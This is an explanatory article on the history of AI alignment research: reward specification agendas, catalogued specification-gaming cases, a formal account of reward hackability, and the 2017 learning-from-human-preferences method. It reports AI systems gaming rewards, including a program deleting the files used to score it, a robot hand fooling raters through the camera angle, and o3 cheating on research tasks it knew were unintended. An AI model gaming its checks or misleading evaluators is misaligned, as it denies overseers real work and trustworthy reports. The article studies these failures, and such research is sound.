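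The June agenda presents the same idea as a practical method for scalable oversight, in which researchers train a model on a few evaluations to predict the reward, then use its predictions everywhere else. Taylor and colleagues cite a similar earlier attempt, a 2014 robotics project by Daniel and colleagues in which a reward learned from human feedback did better than hand-coded ones.

Approval-directed agents still maximize a predicted rating. Christiano acknowledged that such an agent could find actions that distort a person's judgment as soon as she looks at them, and that some safety researchers considered this a deal-breaker.

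### Experiments, and the questions that got less attention

Researchers could now test these problems on existing systems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) provided small test environments for side effects, reward gaming, distributional shift and safe exploration, among other problems. With some tuning, two standard learning algorithms became good at collecting the visible reward, but they failed the tests of whether they did what the designer intended. The failures were expected because nothing in the algorithms addressed these problems. They show that the tests can detect the problems, but not how often the problems would occur outside a toy world. In 2016, Amodei and Jack Clark had also reported that a racing boat in a video game went in circles to collect points.

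The new list was also easier for machine-learning researchers to take up, because safe exploration and distributional shift already had large literatures and working on them didn't require accepting any claim about superintelligence. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls *Concrete Problems* a "landmark paper" and reports that a method that treats the given reward function as incomplete has made some practical progress on avoiding side effects. But it adds that an agent has to understand the value of everything around it, including things its reward function ignores. If so, avoiding side effects such as a broken vase still involves the complexity of human values.

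Neither list includes ontology identification, the problem of what a goal like "make diamond" refers to once the system's model of the world changes. Soares and Fallenstein had made it one of their formal problems in 2014. The sandwich proposal is related, but it assumes the system already has a model of the world and doesn't cover what happens to G when a better model replaces it.

In the June agenda, Amodei and colleagues also wrote little about how a system would respond to being corrected. They mentioned shutdown in a parenthesis, as "an interesting problem in its own right". MIRI's agenda covers the subject at much greater length. One problem it describes is that a system rewarded for shutting down when people want it to has a reason to make them want it to. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that has no incentive to cause or prevent a change of objective, has an incentive to keep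 its objective changeable, and understands how its actions affect the mechanism that makes the change. They knew of no design with all three properties.

Christiano had a reason to worry less about this. He argued in *Abstract approval-direction* that an approval-directed agent would shut down simply because its overseer approved of shutting down, and that some research on ideal rational agents might be unnecessary. He admitted that the overseer must still decide when to doubt the machine's reasoning. The approach also depends on the agent having learned the overseer's judgments correctly.

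Amodei and colleagues described MIRI's work as more philosophical and not much focused on modern machine learning. Taylor and colleagues thought both kinds of research were valuable, but warned against solutions that work on current systems and would predictably fail on highly capable ones.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) drew on both agendas. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the five problems to introduce AI safety, and notes that a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues widened the field to include monitoring and systemic effects. The oldest problem in the table remains open. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), de Font-Reaulx points out that people care about far more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. He proposes that the AI infer some values from others,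 reasoning that human values have a rational structure.

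## Collected cases of hand-written rewards that went wrong

Amodei and colleagues' example of a robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess was hypothetical. Six months later, in December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, described a real system with a similar fault.

### The boat race

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most players take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the boat raced.

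The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as the target reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

Some invented numbers make this less surprising. Suppose each target is worth 10 points and a good racer hits 30 in a minute, scoring 300. A boat that circles the lagoon every five seconds, hitting three targets each time, makes 12 laps in that minute and scores 360. It can also keep circling after the racer has finished the course.

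The learning algorithm worked correctly. People who play CoastRunners already want to win the race, so their scores are a reasonable guide to how well they race, but the agent's only objective was the score.

Clark and Amodei acknowledged that easily measured proxies like this one often work well. For cases where they don't, they suggested letting the agent learn from human demonstrations, having people evaluate its performance, or training it on many games so it could infer what racing games usually reward. They thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. They also warned that a learned reward could be wrong. For example, an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road never matters much.

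### A radio and a pole

Similar failures appeared much earlier in work on evolutionary algorithms. These programs generate many candidate designs, score each with a hand-written "fitness function", and make altered copies of the best. The fitness function does the same job as a reward function.

In 2002, Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* reported an experiment that evolved physical circuits. One circuit picked up radio signals from the oscillators in nearby computers instead of producing its own oscillation, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues recount in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). The boat's loophole was in the rules of the game, which OpenAI could have read beforehand, but few engineers would think to forbid a circuit from using a nearby computer's signals.

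*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes an experiment by Peter Krcah in which closing one loophole opened another. Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced tall towers that scored well without moving. So he changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times as much. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

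Soares described the same pattern in his argument against patching an objective. But random variation and a score were enough to produce it in Krcah's creatures, which had no plans and no knowledge of what Krcah wanted.

### How the lists were made

Researchers in digital evolution had mostly told such stories at conferences and in their own labs. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection, with the people who had submitted them as co-authors. They sorted the stories into four groups:

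- fitness functions that didn't capture what the researcher wanted
- bugs in software or hardware that the algorithm exploited
- results that were better than the researcher had expected
- results that resembled something in nature

Only the first two groups show hand-written rewards going wrong. One evolved optical system beat earlier designs by a factor of two but included a lens more than 20 metres thick. In another case, software for braking aircraft on a carrier deck got a perfect score by producing a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero.

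Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started a public spreadsheet in April 2018 with about 30 cases. She merged existing lists, took new submissions through an online form, and left out behaviour that was merely surprising. By April 2020 the list had about 60 cases (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, DeepMind, 2020). An undated copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 74 lines including headers, so it holds at most about 70 cases. The live list may have grown since.

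The article defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and it sorts cases by cause.

| Cause | Example | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for steps along the way | The CoastRunners boat | The steps paid better than the finish |
| An incomplete description of the result | A robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on a blue one, and flipped the red block over | The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face |
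| A faulty learned reward | A robot hand hovered in front of an object, so that it seemed to be grasping it | Human raters judged from a misleading camera angle |
| A false assumption about the environment | A simulated walker hooked its legs together and slid along the ground | The designer trusted the simulator's physics |
| Tampering with the objective | A traffic system nudges its users towards destinations that are easy to reach (hypothetical) | The system can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy |

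The boat doesn't fit its row very well. Krakovna and colleagues say the agent received "shaping" rewards, which are extra rewards that make a task easier to learn, but in OpenAI's account the points were the game's own score. The game's designers wrote that score for human players, and OpenAI borrowed it. Anyone who trains a system on a number that already exists, such as sales or clicks, could make the same mistake.

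The article's only example of tampering is hypothetical, but one story in Lehman and colleagues' collection seems close to a real one. GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty computer programs. In one experiment, it scored each candidate program by comparing the program's output with the correct output, stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the scoring program gave every candidate perfect marks.

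### What a list of failures can establish

The lists show that specification gaming happens in many kinds of system, including circuits, simulated animals, program repair and video games, and that competent researchers fail to foresee it. With several dozen cases on record, it is harder to believe that the next designer will avoid every loophole, even though each one looks easy to avoid once somebody has pointed it out.

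The lists can't show how often hand-written rewards go wrong. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and then picked the best ones. Nobody submits a fitness function that worked as intended, so a collection would look much the same whether one project in three went wrong or one in a thousand. Lehman and colleagues do write that a gap between the intended and the actual selection is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users, but that describes how common the gap is among surprises, not among all projects.

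An experiment with a fixed number of attempts is more informative. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues (2022) wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings and that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five. But Pan and colleagues wrote those rewards to study the problem, so five in nine isn't the rate for rewards that engineers write for practical use.

Many of the stories also end with a repair. Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to walk but got tall ones that fell over, because falling produced a high average speed. He removed this advantage by letting each creature settle before he began measuring. Charles Ofria needed three attempts to stop digital organisms from reproducing faster. The organisms first evolved to stop reproducing whenever they were in his test environment, then to get past the test by chance, and only his third method worked. But a group of physicists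 gave up after the algorithm exploited a second error in their model of carbon atoms. Patching therefore works fairly often when somebody is watching, the system is weak and a failure does no harm, but the early writers were worried about a machine that met none of these conditions.

Krakovna and colleagues explain why hand-written rewards may cause more trouble as algorithms improve. A weak algorithm may miss an intricate loophole and produce something close to what the designer wanted, while a stronger one finds it. They add that the same inventiveness produced AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and that there is no objective way to distinguish brilliant solutions from gaming the reward.

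Judging by the dates, the collections of these cases supported a move away from hand-written rewards that had already begun. Lehman and colleagues' collection and Krakovna's list appeared in 2018, after the 2017 experiment in which people compared clips of a system's behaviour. Even the boat example came six months after the June 2016 agenda proposed learning a reward from human evaluations. A few of the stories are much older, though, and researchers may have heard them at conferences. The collections also include learned rewards that failed, such as the one for the robot hand, so they are not straightforward evidence for learning the objective.

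### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse and colleagues looked for a proxy that could never lead a system astray. Suppose J₁ is the total reward that a policy can expect under the true reward function, and J₂ is the total it can expect under the proxy. The pair is "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The policy π scores higher than π′ under the proxy but lower under the true reward function. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

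One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It either cleans each room or leaves it alone, and its total reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The proxy never prefers a plan that cleans fewer rooms |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen together |
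| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen, which is worth more |

So a designer can sometimes leave things out safely, but whether it is safe depends on small changes in what people want. Leaving things out becomes riskier if the robot can act at random. For example, the proxy in the top row ignores the kitchen. A policy that always cleans the attic and nothing else earns 1 under both reward functions. Another policy, which always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, earns 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward function. The two reward functions rank these policies in opposite orders, so they are now hackable.

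Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If every randomized policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward function does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same score. The same is true if only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy are considered. But when the number of policies is finite, as in the table, unhackable proxies outside these two cases always exist.

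The theorem holds wherever the proxy came from, so it covers reward models and reward functions from inverse reinforcement learning as well as hand-written ones. Skalse and colleagues concluded that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" and recommended using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before relying on it.

They acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It counts a proxy for washing dishes as hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though no dishwashing robot will come across that policy in training. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that people who trained systems on learned rewards had usually avoided it.

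*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what engineers worry about. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes the dishwasher case. It would probably include the boat, because human players' scores presumably rise with good racing, and an agent that circles in a lagoon races worse than they do.

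### Language models that game a stated task

The CoastRunners agent couldn't have known it was cheating, because it had no concept of a race. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, made this point in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) and contrasted the agent with language models, which can usually describe what their users want.

METR gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 programming and AI research tasks and looked for attempts to get a high score without doing the work. It found them in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 made such an attempt in every run. METR suggested that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring program, or because the tasks were harder. The rates differ too much between sets of tasks for either to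 serve as a general failure rate. METR also thought it had probably missed some cases. It knew of only one comparable attempt by the people who did the same tasks, although they earned more for higher scores.

After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan was what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. Soares and Fallenstein had argued in 2014 that a machine could understand the goal its builders intended without adopting it, and o3 looks like a modest real example. On some other tasks, however, o3 consistently said it had done what the user wanted, and METR acknowledged that a model might treat a test as a game where unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

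Bondarenko and colleagues found specification gaming in models playing chess (*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, 2025). To see how far it extends, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight settings, five of which don't involve programming (*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, 2026). In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model they tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Companies have since replaced these models, and the researchers designed each setting to offer an opportunity to cheat, so the rates don't apply to everyday use.

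They also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Every model gamed its tasks more often after the training, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. They couldn't tell whether the models had learned particular tricks in training or a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

Telling models not to cheat had mixed results. In METR's test, general instructions not to cheat made almost no difference to o3 on one task. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues named the exact behaviour to avoid, which made it less frequent in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. In the sales setting, the rate fell to nearly zero. But they could name the behaviour because they had designed the loophole, and they expect such instructions to work less well in real use, where nobody has a full list of loopholes.

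## The 2017 experiment with human comparisons

When Clark and Amodei described the circling boat, they suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped it. Six months later, in June 2017, Amodei and five co-authors at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017), in which they used human feedback in place of a hand-written reward function to train simulated robots and Atari players. People watched pairs of short clips of the agents and picked the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward.

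The method is meant for tasks in which a person can recognize a good result but can't define or produce one. Someone who wants a robot to scramble an egg would have to write a reward in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how. She could demonstrate the task and use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward, but that doesn't help if the robot has many joints and a body unlike hers. She could also reward the robot herself while it practises, but this would take far too long. The Atari agents practised for 50 million steps, which is more than 900 hours per run at about 15 steps per second.

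### Earlier experiments with ratings and rankings

In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), people watched a program play Tetris and signaled whether its moves were good or bad. The program learned to predict these signals and chose the move with the best predicted signal. By its third game it was clearing about 66 lines. Programs that learned from the game alone eventually did much better. One cleared more than 580,000 lines, but it needed 3,000 games to do so.

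Knox and Stone warned that trainers raise their standards as a learner improves, so a move that earns praise in the first game may earn none in the third. Comparing two clips partly avoids this problem, because the person holds both clips to the same standard.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) proposed learning from rankings in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*. A robot demonstrates a behaviour, an expert ranks it against others, and the robot uses the rankings to estimate what the expert wants and find a better behaviour to try. The three researchers had robot swarms in mind, where an expert may know what the whole swarm should do but not how to reward each robot for its part.

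In *APRIL* (2012), the same three researchers reduced the number of rankings needed by having the robot choose demonstrations that would reveal more about the expert's wishes. They tried this on two simulated problems, driving a weak car up a mountain and setting drug doses for a cancer patient. About 15 rankings were enough to match an inverse reinforcement learning method that had seen an expert's solution. But the expert doing the ranking was a program. In the cancer problem, it used a hand-written formula, preferring whichever treatment left the smaller sum of tumour size and drug toxicity after 12 months.

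That year, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli asked their expert, which was also a program, to compare short snippets instead of whole performances. Both snippets in a pair started from the same situation, and in a bicycle-riding task they lasted a few seconds.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they follow Akrour and colleagues in their basic approach and Wilson and colleagues in how they ask for preferences. Their contribution was to scale this up. Akrour and colleagues had scored behaviour with a weighted sum of features, whereas the 2017 reward model was a neural network that, in the Atari games, worked directly from the picture on the screen. Short clips also made each question quick to answer, so Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues with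 less than ten times as much human time.

### Three processes running together

The 2017 system runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulation, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell".
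3. A second training process adjusts the reward model to fit the person's answers.

The policy starts out acting randomly, so people first compare clips of a robot flailing. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the robot comparisons and 500 of the 5,500 Atari comparisons at this stage. As the policy improves, people compare clips of its new behaviour, their answers change the reward model, and the policy has to adapt to the new rewards. People are asked for comparisons less often over time, but the requests don't stop.

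The system trains three versions of the reward model on different samples of the answers and shows the pairs of clips on which the versions disagree most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks choosing pairs at random worked better.

Disagreement among the three predictions affects only the choice of questions. The policy trains on their average, however uncertain that average is. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human's only move is to state a preference. But the robot in that game has an incentive to find out what the person wants, while the 2017 policy only maximizes the current estimate. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the system "separates learning the goal from learning the behaviour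 to achieve it".

### From choices to rewards

A person's answer indicates which clip is better, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every moment. Christiano and colleagues connected the two with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(1 over 2) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

Here S₁ is the sum of the predicted rewards over the first clip, and S₂ is the sum over the second. This is the noisily rational model of choice with two options and a beta of 1. The gap between the two sums predicts how often a person will prefer one clip to the other, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

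Suppose the reward model gives the first clip a total of 2.0 and the second 1.0. Then exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.0) is 2.72, so the chance that a person prefers the first clip is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73.1%. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same answer, because only the difference matters.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The prediction then becomes 0.9 × 73.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 70.8%.

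Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what the person actually chose:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ × log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ × log P(2 over 1)]

The sum runs over all recorded comparisons. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If she chose the second, the values are reversed, and for a tie both are ½. The system discards "can't tell" answers. In the example, with the 10% allowance, the pair adds 0.35 to the loss if she chooses the first clip and 1.23 if she chooses the second.

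The allowance for mistakes matters most when one clip is obviously better. Suppose the first clip's total reward is 10 points higher and the person comparing the clips presses the wrong key. Without the allowance, this mistake adds about 10 to the loss, and training will distort the rewards to make the mistake look more likely. With the allowance, it adds only about 3.

An Atari clip has 25 steps, and a comparison doesn't identify which of them made the clip better. The reward model has to learn this from many comparisons. For example, if people keep choosing clips in which the ball gets past the opponent, assigning more reward to those moments will reduce the loss.

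### Robot tasks and Atari games

Most of the tests used tasks that already had a hand-written reward function, so that Christiano and colleagues could measure how well the system did without it. To hide the function from the system, they covered the score on the Atari screen with a black rectangle. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can learn from "game over" that it has done something wrong.

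"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared training on answers from people, on answers from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and on the true reward itself.

On eight simulated robot tasks, such as walking and swimming, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. With 1,400 answers from the program, the system did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because the reward model also gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward, which makes the task easier to learn.

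People's answers were between half as useful as the program's and equally useful, depending on the task, except in one task where a four-legged robot had to run. In that task, people's answers were more useful. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this helped more than the hand-written reward's bonus for staying upright.

The seven Atari games were harder. Each human run used 5,500 comparisons.

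| Game | Result compared with training on the game's own score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider and Pong | The program's answers matched it or came close, with only 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest | The program's answers nearly matched it in the end, but learning was slower |
| Q*bert | The program's answers nearly matched it in the end; with people's answers, the agent never got past the first level |
| Space Invaders and Breakout | The program's answers never matched it, though the agent improved a lot |
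| Enduro | People's answers beat it |

In most of the games, people's answers worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. The agent may have done badly at Q*bert because clips of a second or two from that game are hard to follow. In the driving game Enduro, the player gets points for overtaking, and an agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes anyone. People tended to prefer clips in which the agent made some progress towards passing a car, so it had something to learn from much earlier.

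DeepMind's announcement describes the results on these games a little differently from the paper. Leike and colleagues wrote that the system "failed to work at all" on Q*bert and Breakout, although the paper reports Breakout scores of 20, or 50 with enough of the program's answers. They also called the Enduro result superhuman, while the paper calls it comparable to that of DQN, an older learning algorithm.

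Each result based on people's answers comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of three or five runs. The measured differences between people and the program are therefore rough, particularly since the contractors worked at uneven rates and sometimes disagreed with one another.

People took 3 to 5 seconds to answer a typical question, so each task required between half an hour and five hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of answers needed would soon save little money. The 5,500 pairs of clips in an Atari run contain 275,000 steps, or about 0.5% of the agent's experience.

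### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Three further tests had no existing reward function to recover. The researchers used 900 comparisons to teach a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, 800 to teach another robot to move forward on one leg, and roughly 1,300 to teach the Enduro car to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. The backflip took less than an hour of a person's time, during which the robot got about 70 hours of simulated practice.

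OpenAI's 2017 announcement, *Learning from human preferences*, compares a backflip learned from human feedback with one learned from a hand-written reward. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing the reward function, which multiplies the robot's backward spin by a factor that depends mainly on height. The robot trained on it did flip, but less elegantly.

The paper calls it "unclear" how anyone could write a reward for these new behaviours, yet OpenAI wrote one for the backflip in only a few lines. Judging was still quicker and gave a nicer backflip. The researchers did the judging themselves in all three tests, and also decided by eye how well the robots had done. Their assessments are weaker evidence than the Atari scores, although these tests are much closer to the situation the method is for.

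Amodei said in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) that the results were so far limited to very simple environments. He suggested that people might teach a system faster if they could use language or point to the part of the screen that showed good behaviour.

### When the comparisons stop early

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. In one variant, they collected comparisons only at the start of training, so the reward model received no new ones as the policy continued to train.

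In Pong, a player wins a point by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle and loses one by missing the ball. With only the early comparisons, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

Leike and colleagues explain that without new feedback, the reward model has to estimate the reward for situations nobody has judged. If its estimate is too high, the policy learns to reach those situations. Early in training, a Pong agent can't keep a rally going, so the early clips presumably contained few long rallies for people to judge.

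This is a small test of the frozen reward function that Hibbard proposed in 2001 and Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016. The Pong agent shows how freezing the reward can go wrong even in a simple game. A reward model trained on the play of experts as well as beginners might have done better. But there are no such examples to train on when a system does things that no earlier player has done, as Hibbard's machine was supposed to.

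If people keep comparing clips, they will eventually see a rally that scores no points next to a winning shot and choose the winning shot. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback needs to continue alongside the reinforcement learning, so someone has to keep comparing clips for as long as the policy is changing.

They also tested whether comparisons work better than scores. They had found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores. In this test, however, a program supplied the true total reward of each clip, so human inconsistency could not affect the results. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied so widely that they were hard to predict. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

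### The hand that only seemed to grasp

Continued feedback doesn't help when the people giving it are mistaken. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people comparing the clips. Krakovna and colleagues later included this example in their article.

The reward model was trained to predict which clip people would prefer, and here, unlike in Pong, it did so correctly. People preferred the clips in which the hand seemed to hold the object, so a more accurate reward model would have made the same prediction, and more comparisons of clips from the same camera would have confirmed it.

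OpenAI's researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. They could do this because they noticed the trick and knew what a real grasp looks like. The copied painting in Christiano's example would be much harder to catch. OpenAI acknowledged that the method is limited by how well the people giving feedback can recognize good behaviour.

A clip can also leave out something that matters. The original reward functions for the robot tasks penalized large torques, or strong twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because a person watching a video can't see torque. That was reasonable for a fair test of the method, but someone building a real robot might care a lot about strain on its motors, and comparing videos wouldn't teach the robot to avoid it.

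### A hidden reward function

Christiano and colleagues gave the contractors written instructions for each task, so the contractors didn't have to decide for themselves what a good walk or a good game was. For a one-legged hopping robot, the first priority was moving its centre to the right, with height as a tiebreaker. For a robot arm reaching for a red dot, staying at a middling distance throughout the clip was better than being near the dot for part of it and far away for the rest. The Atari contractors first played the game for five minutes, and their instructions listed what counted as good and bad play.

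In these tasks, people were conveying an objective that somebody had already written down twice, once as a reward function and once in English. The results show that non-experts can convey such an objective to a neural network with little effort, through judgments alone. They don't show that the same method would work for things people value but have never spelled out, though the backflip is a modest step in that direction.

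Using the Bradley–Terry formula also means assuming that people's choices reflect a hidden reward function, with some noise. Akrour and colleagues had stated a similar assumption in *Programming by Feedback* (2014), where they described the user's "true (unknown)" utility function and treated each stated preference as a noisy reading of it. They recognized that a user might change her mind, or that several users might take turns, and they allowed for both by letting the amount of noise vary.

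A person might prefer clip A to clip B, B to C, and C to A, for instance because she notices speed in one pair and balance in another. No set of reward totals for the three clips can reproduce all of these choices. The best fit gives the clips equal totals and predicts a 50% chance for every pair, which is also the best fit for someone who presses keys at random.

The reward model treats disagreement between people similarly. If 60% of raters prefer a fast walk and 40% prefer a steady one, the model fits best, leaving aside the 10% allowance, when it gives the fast walk a reward 0.41 higher. It therefore treats a divided group as one person with a mild preference. The policy then maximizes the reward, so if nothing else distinguishes the two walks, the robot will always choose the fast one, and the 40% will never get the walk they preferred.

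The experiment could hardly have tested whether people's values take the form of a hidden reward function, because in 15 of its 18 tasks the researchers had hidden an existing reward function from the agent.

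## The 2018 reward modeling agenda

Many real tasks, such as answering emails or running a business, don't come with a reward function. In November 2018 Jan Leike, David Krueger, Tom Everitt, Miljan Martic, Vishal Maini and Shane Legg, working at DeepMind, proposed a way to extend the 2017 method to such tasks in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They wanted agents that behave as their users intend, but stressed that their plan might not produce such agents.

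Like the 2017 system, the plan separates learning what to achieve (the reward model) from learning how to achieve it (the policy). Users could give feedback by comparing clips, demonstrating a task, supplying examples of finished results or, eventually, giving instructions in ordinary language.

Leike and colleagues expected several practical benefits from this separation. When something goes wrong, engineers can check whether the reward model or the policy caused the problem. They can also put a better learning algorithm into the same setup. Because the user judges only results, the agent can find methods the user would never have thought of, as AlphaGo did with Move 37.

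### Two assumptions

The plan assumes that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

Leike and colleagues support the idea that intentions can be learned by pointing out that most people manage to work out what others want, and that neural networks had already learned fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between cats and dogs, from labelled examples. Neither comparison is very close. People start with a great deal of common ground that Armstrong and Mindermann thought a machine would lack. And an image classifier, unlike a reward model, doesn't face an agent searching for the cases it gets wrong.

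"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" draws on complexity theory to support its claim that judging outcomes is easier than producing the right behavior. Finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once can take enormously long with known methods, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. Most computer scientists believe that this gap between finding and checking is real. But if an agent reports that no such route exists, there is nothing to follow, and nobody knows a quick way to check the claim in general. The claim that a program has no security holes poses a similar problem.

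Leike and colleagues mention a related exception. Judging the answer to a yes-or-no question may require working it out yourself. They thought asking the agent for an explanation would solve this, since an explanation is usually easier to judge than to produce.

### An argument that a good reward function exists

Leike and colleagues hoped that reward modeling would deal with a whole class of problems at once, including side effects, interference with off-switches, and agents that cheat when nobody is watching. To justify this ambition, they gave a short proof. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves acceptably. If H isn't empty, define a reward function that looks at the agent's history h every few steps:

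r(h) = 1 if h is in H, and 0 otherwise

An agent that always stays in H collects every payment, so an agent that maximizes this reward will behave acceptably.

The proof needs a slightly stronger premise than the one the paper gives. It works if some policy keeps the agent in H whatever the world does. Suppose that on half of all afternoons a draught blows the vase over, whatever the cleaning robot does. If H contains only the afternoons on which the vase survives, H isn't empty, but no policy can guarantee that the agent stays in it. One easy repair is to count a vase broken by the wind as acceptable.

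A more serious limitation is that the proof shows only that r exists, not how to learn it. The function r is just a list of the acceptable histories with a 1 beside each. If a robot chooses one of four moves at each of 20 steps, there are 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible sequences, and a user can judge perhaps a few thousand of them. The reward model has to predict the rest. If it is wrong about only one in a hundred million, it still mislabels about 11,000, and a reward maximizer has no reason to avoid the bad sequences that the model labels acceptable.

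The proof does answer one possible objection, that no reward function could make an agent leave its off-switch alone. But even this requires a reward that can depend on the agent's whole history. The reward model in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) took only four frames of a game at a time as input. If a robot breaks a vase and sweeps up the pieces, a reward model that receives only an image of the clean floor afterwards can't penalize the robot for breaking the vase.

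Leike and colleagues add that the reward model must be able to represent r, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalize correctly, and that the trained agent must behave nearly as well as an optimal one. Almost all of the difficulty is in meeting these conditions.

### Agents that help to judge other agents

People cannot judge some results unaided because the results are too long or technical, as with machine code, or appear too slowly, as with the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem. For such tasks, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, in which agents trained on easier tasks help the user judge harder ones.

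Suppose someone wants to train an agent to write fantasy novels. On her own, she would have to read a whole book to give one piece of feedback. Instead, she judges the novel using reports from helper agents, which summarize the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each helper's task is easier than writing a novel, and she trains the helpers by reward modeling too.

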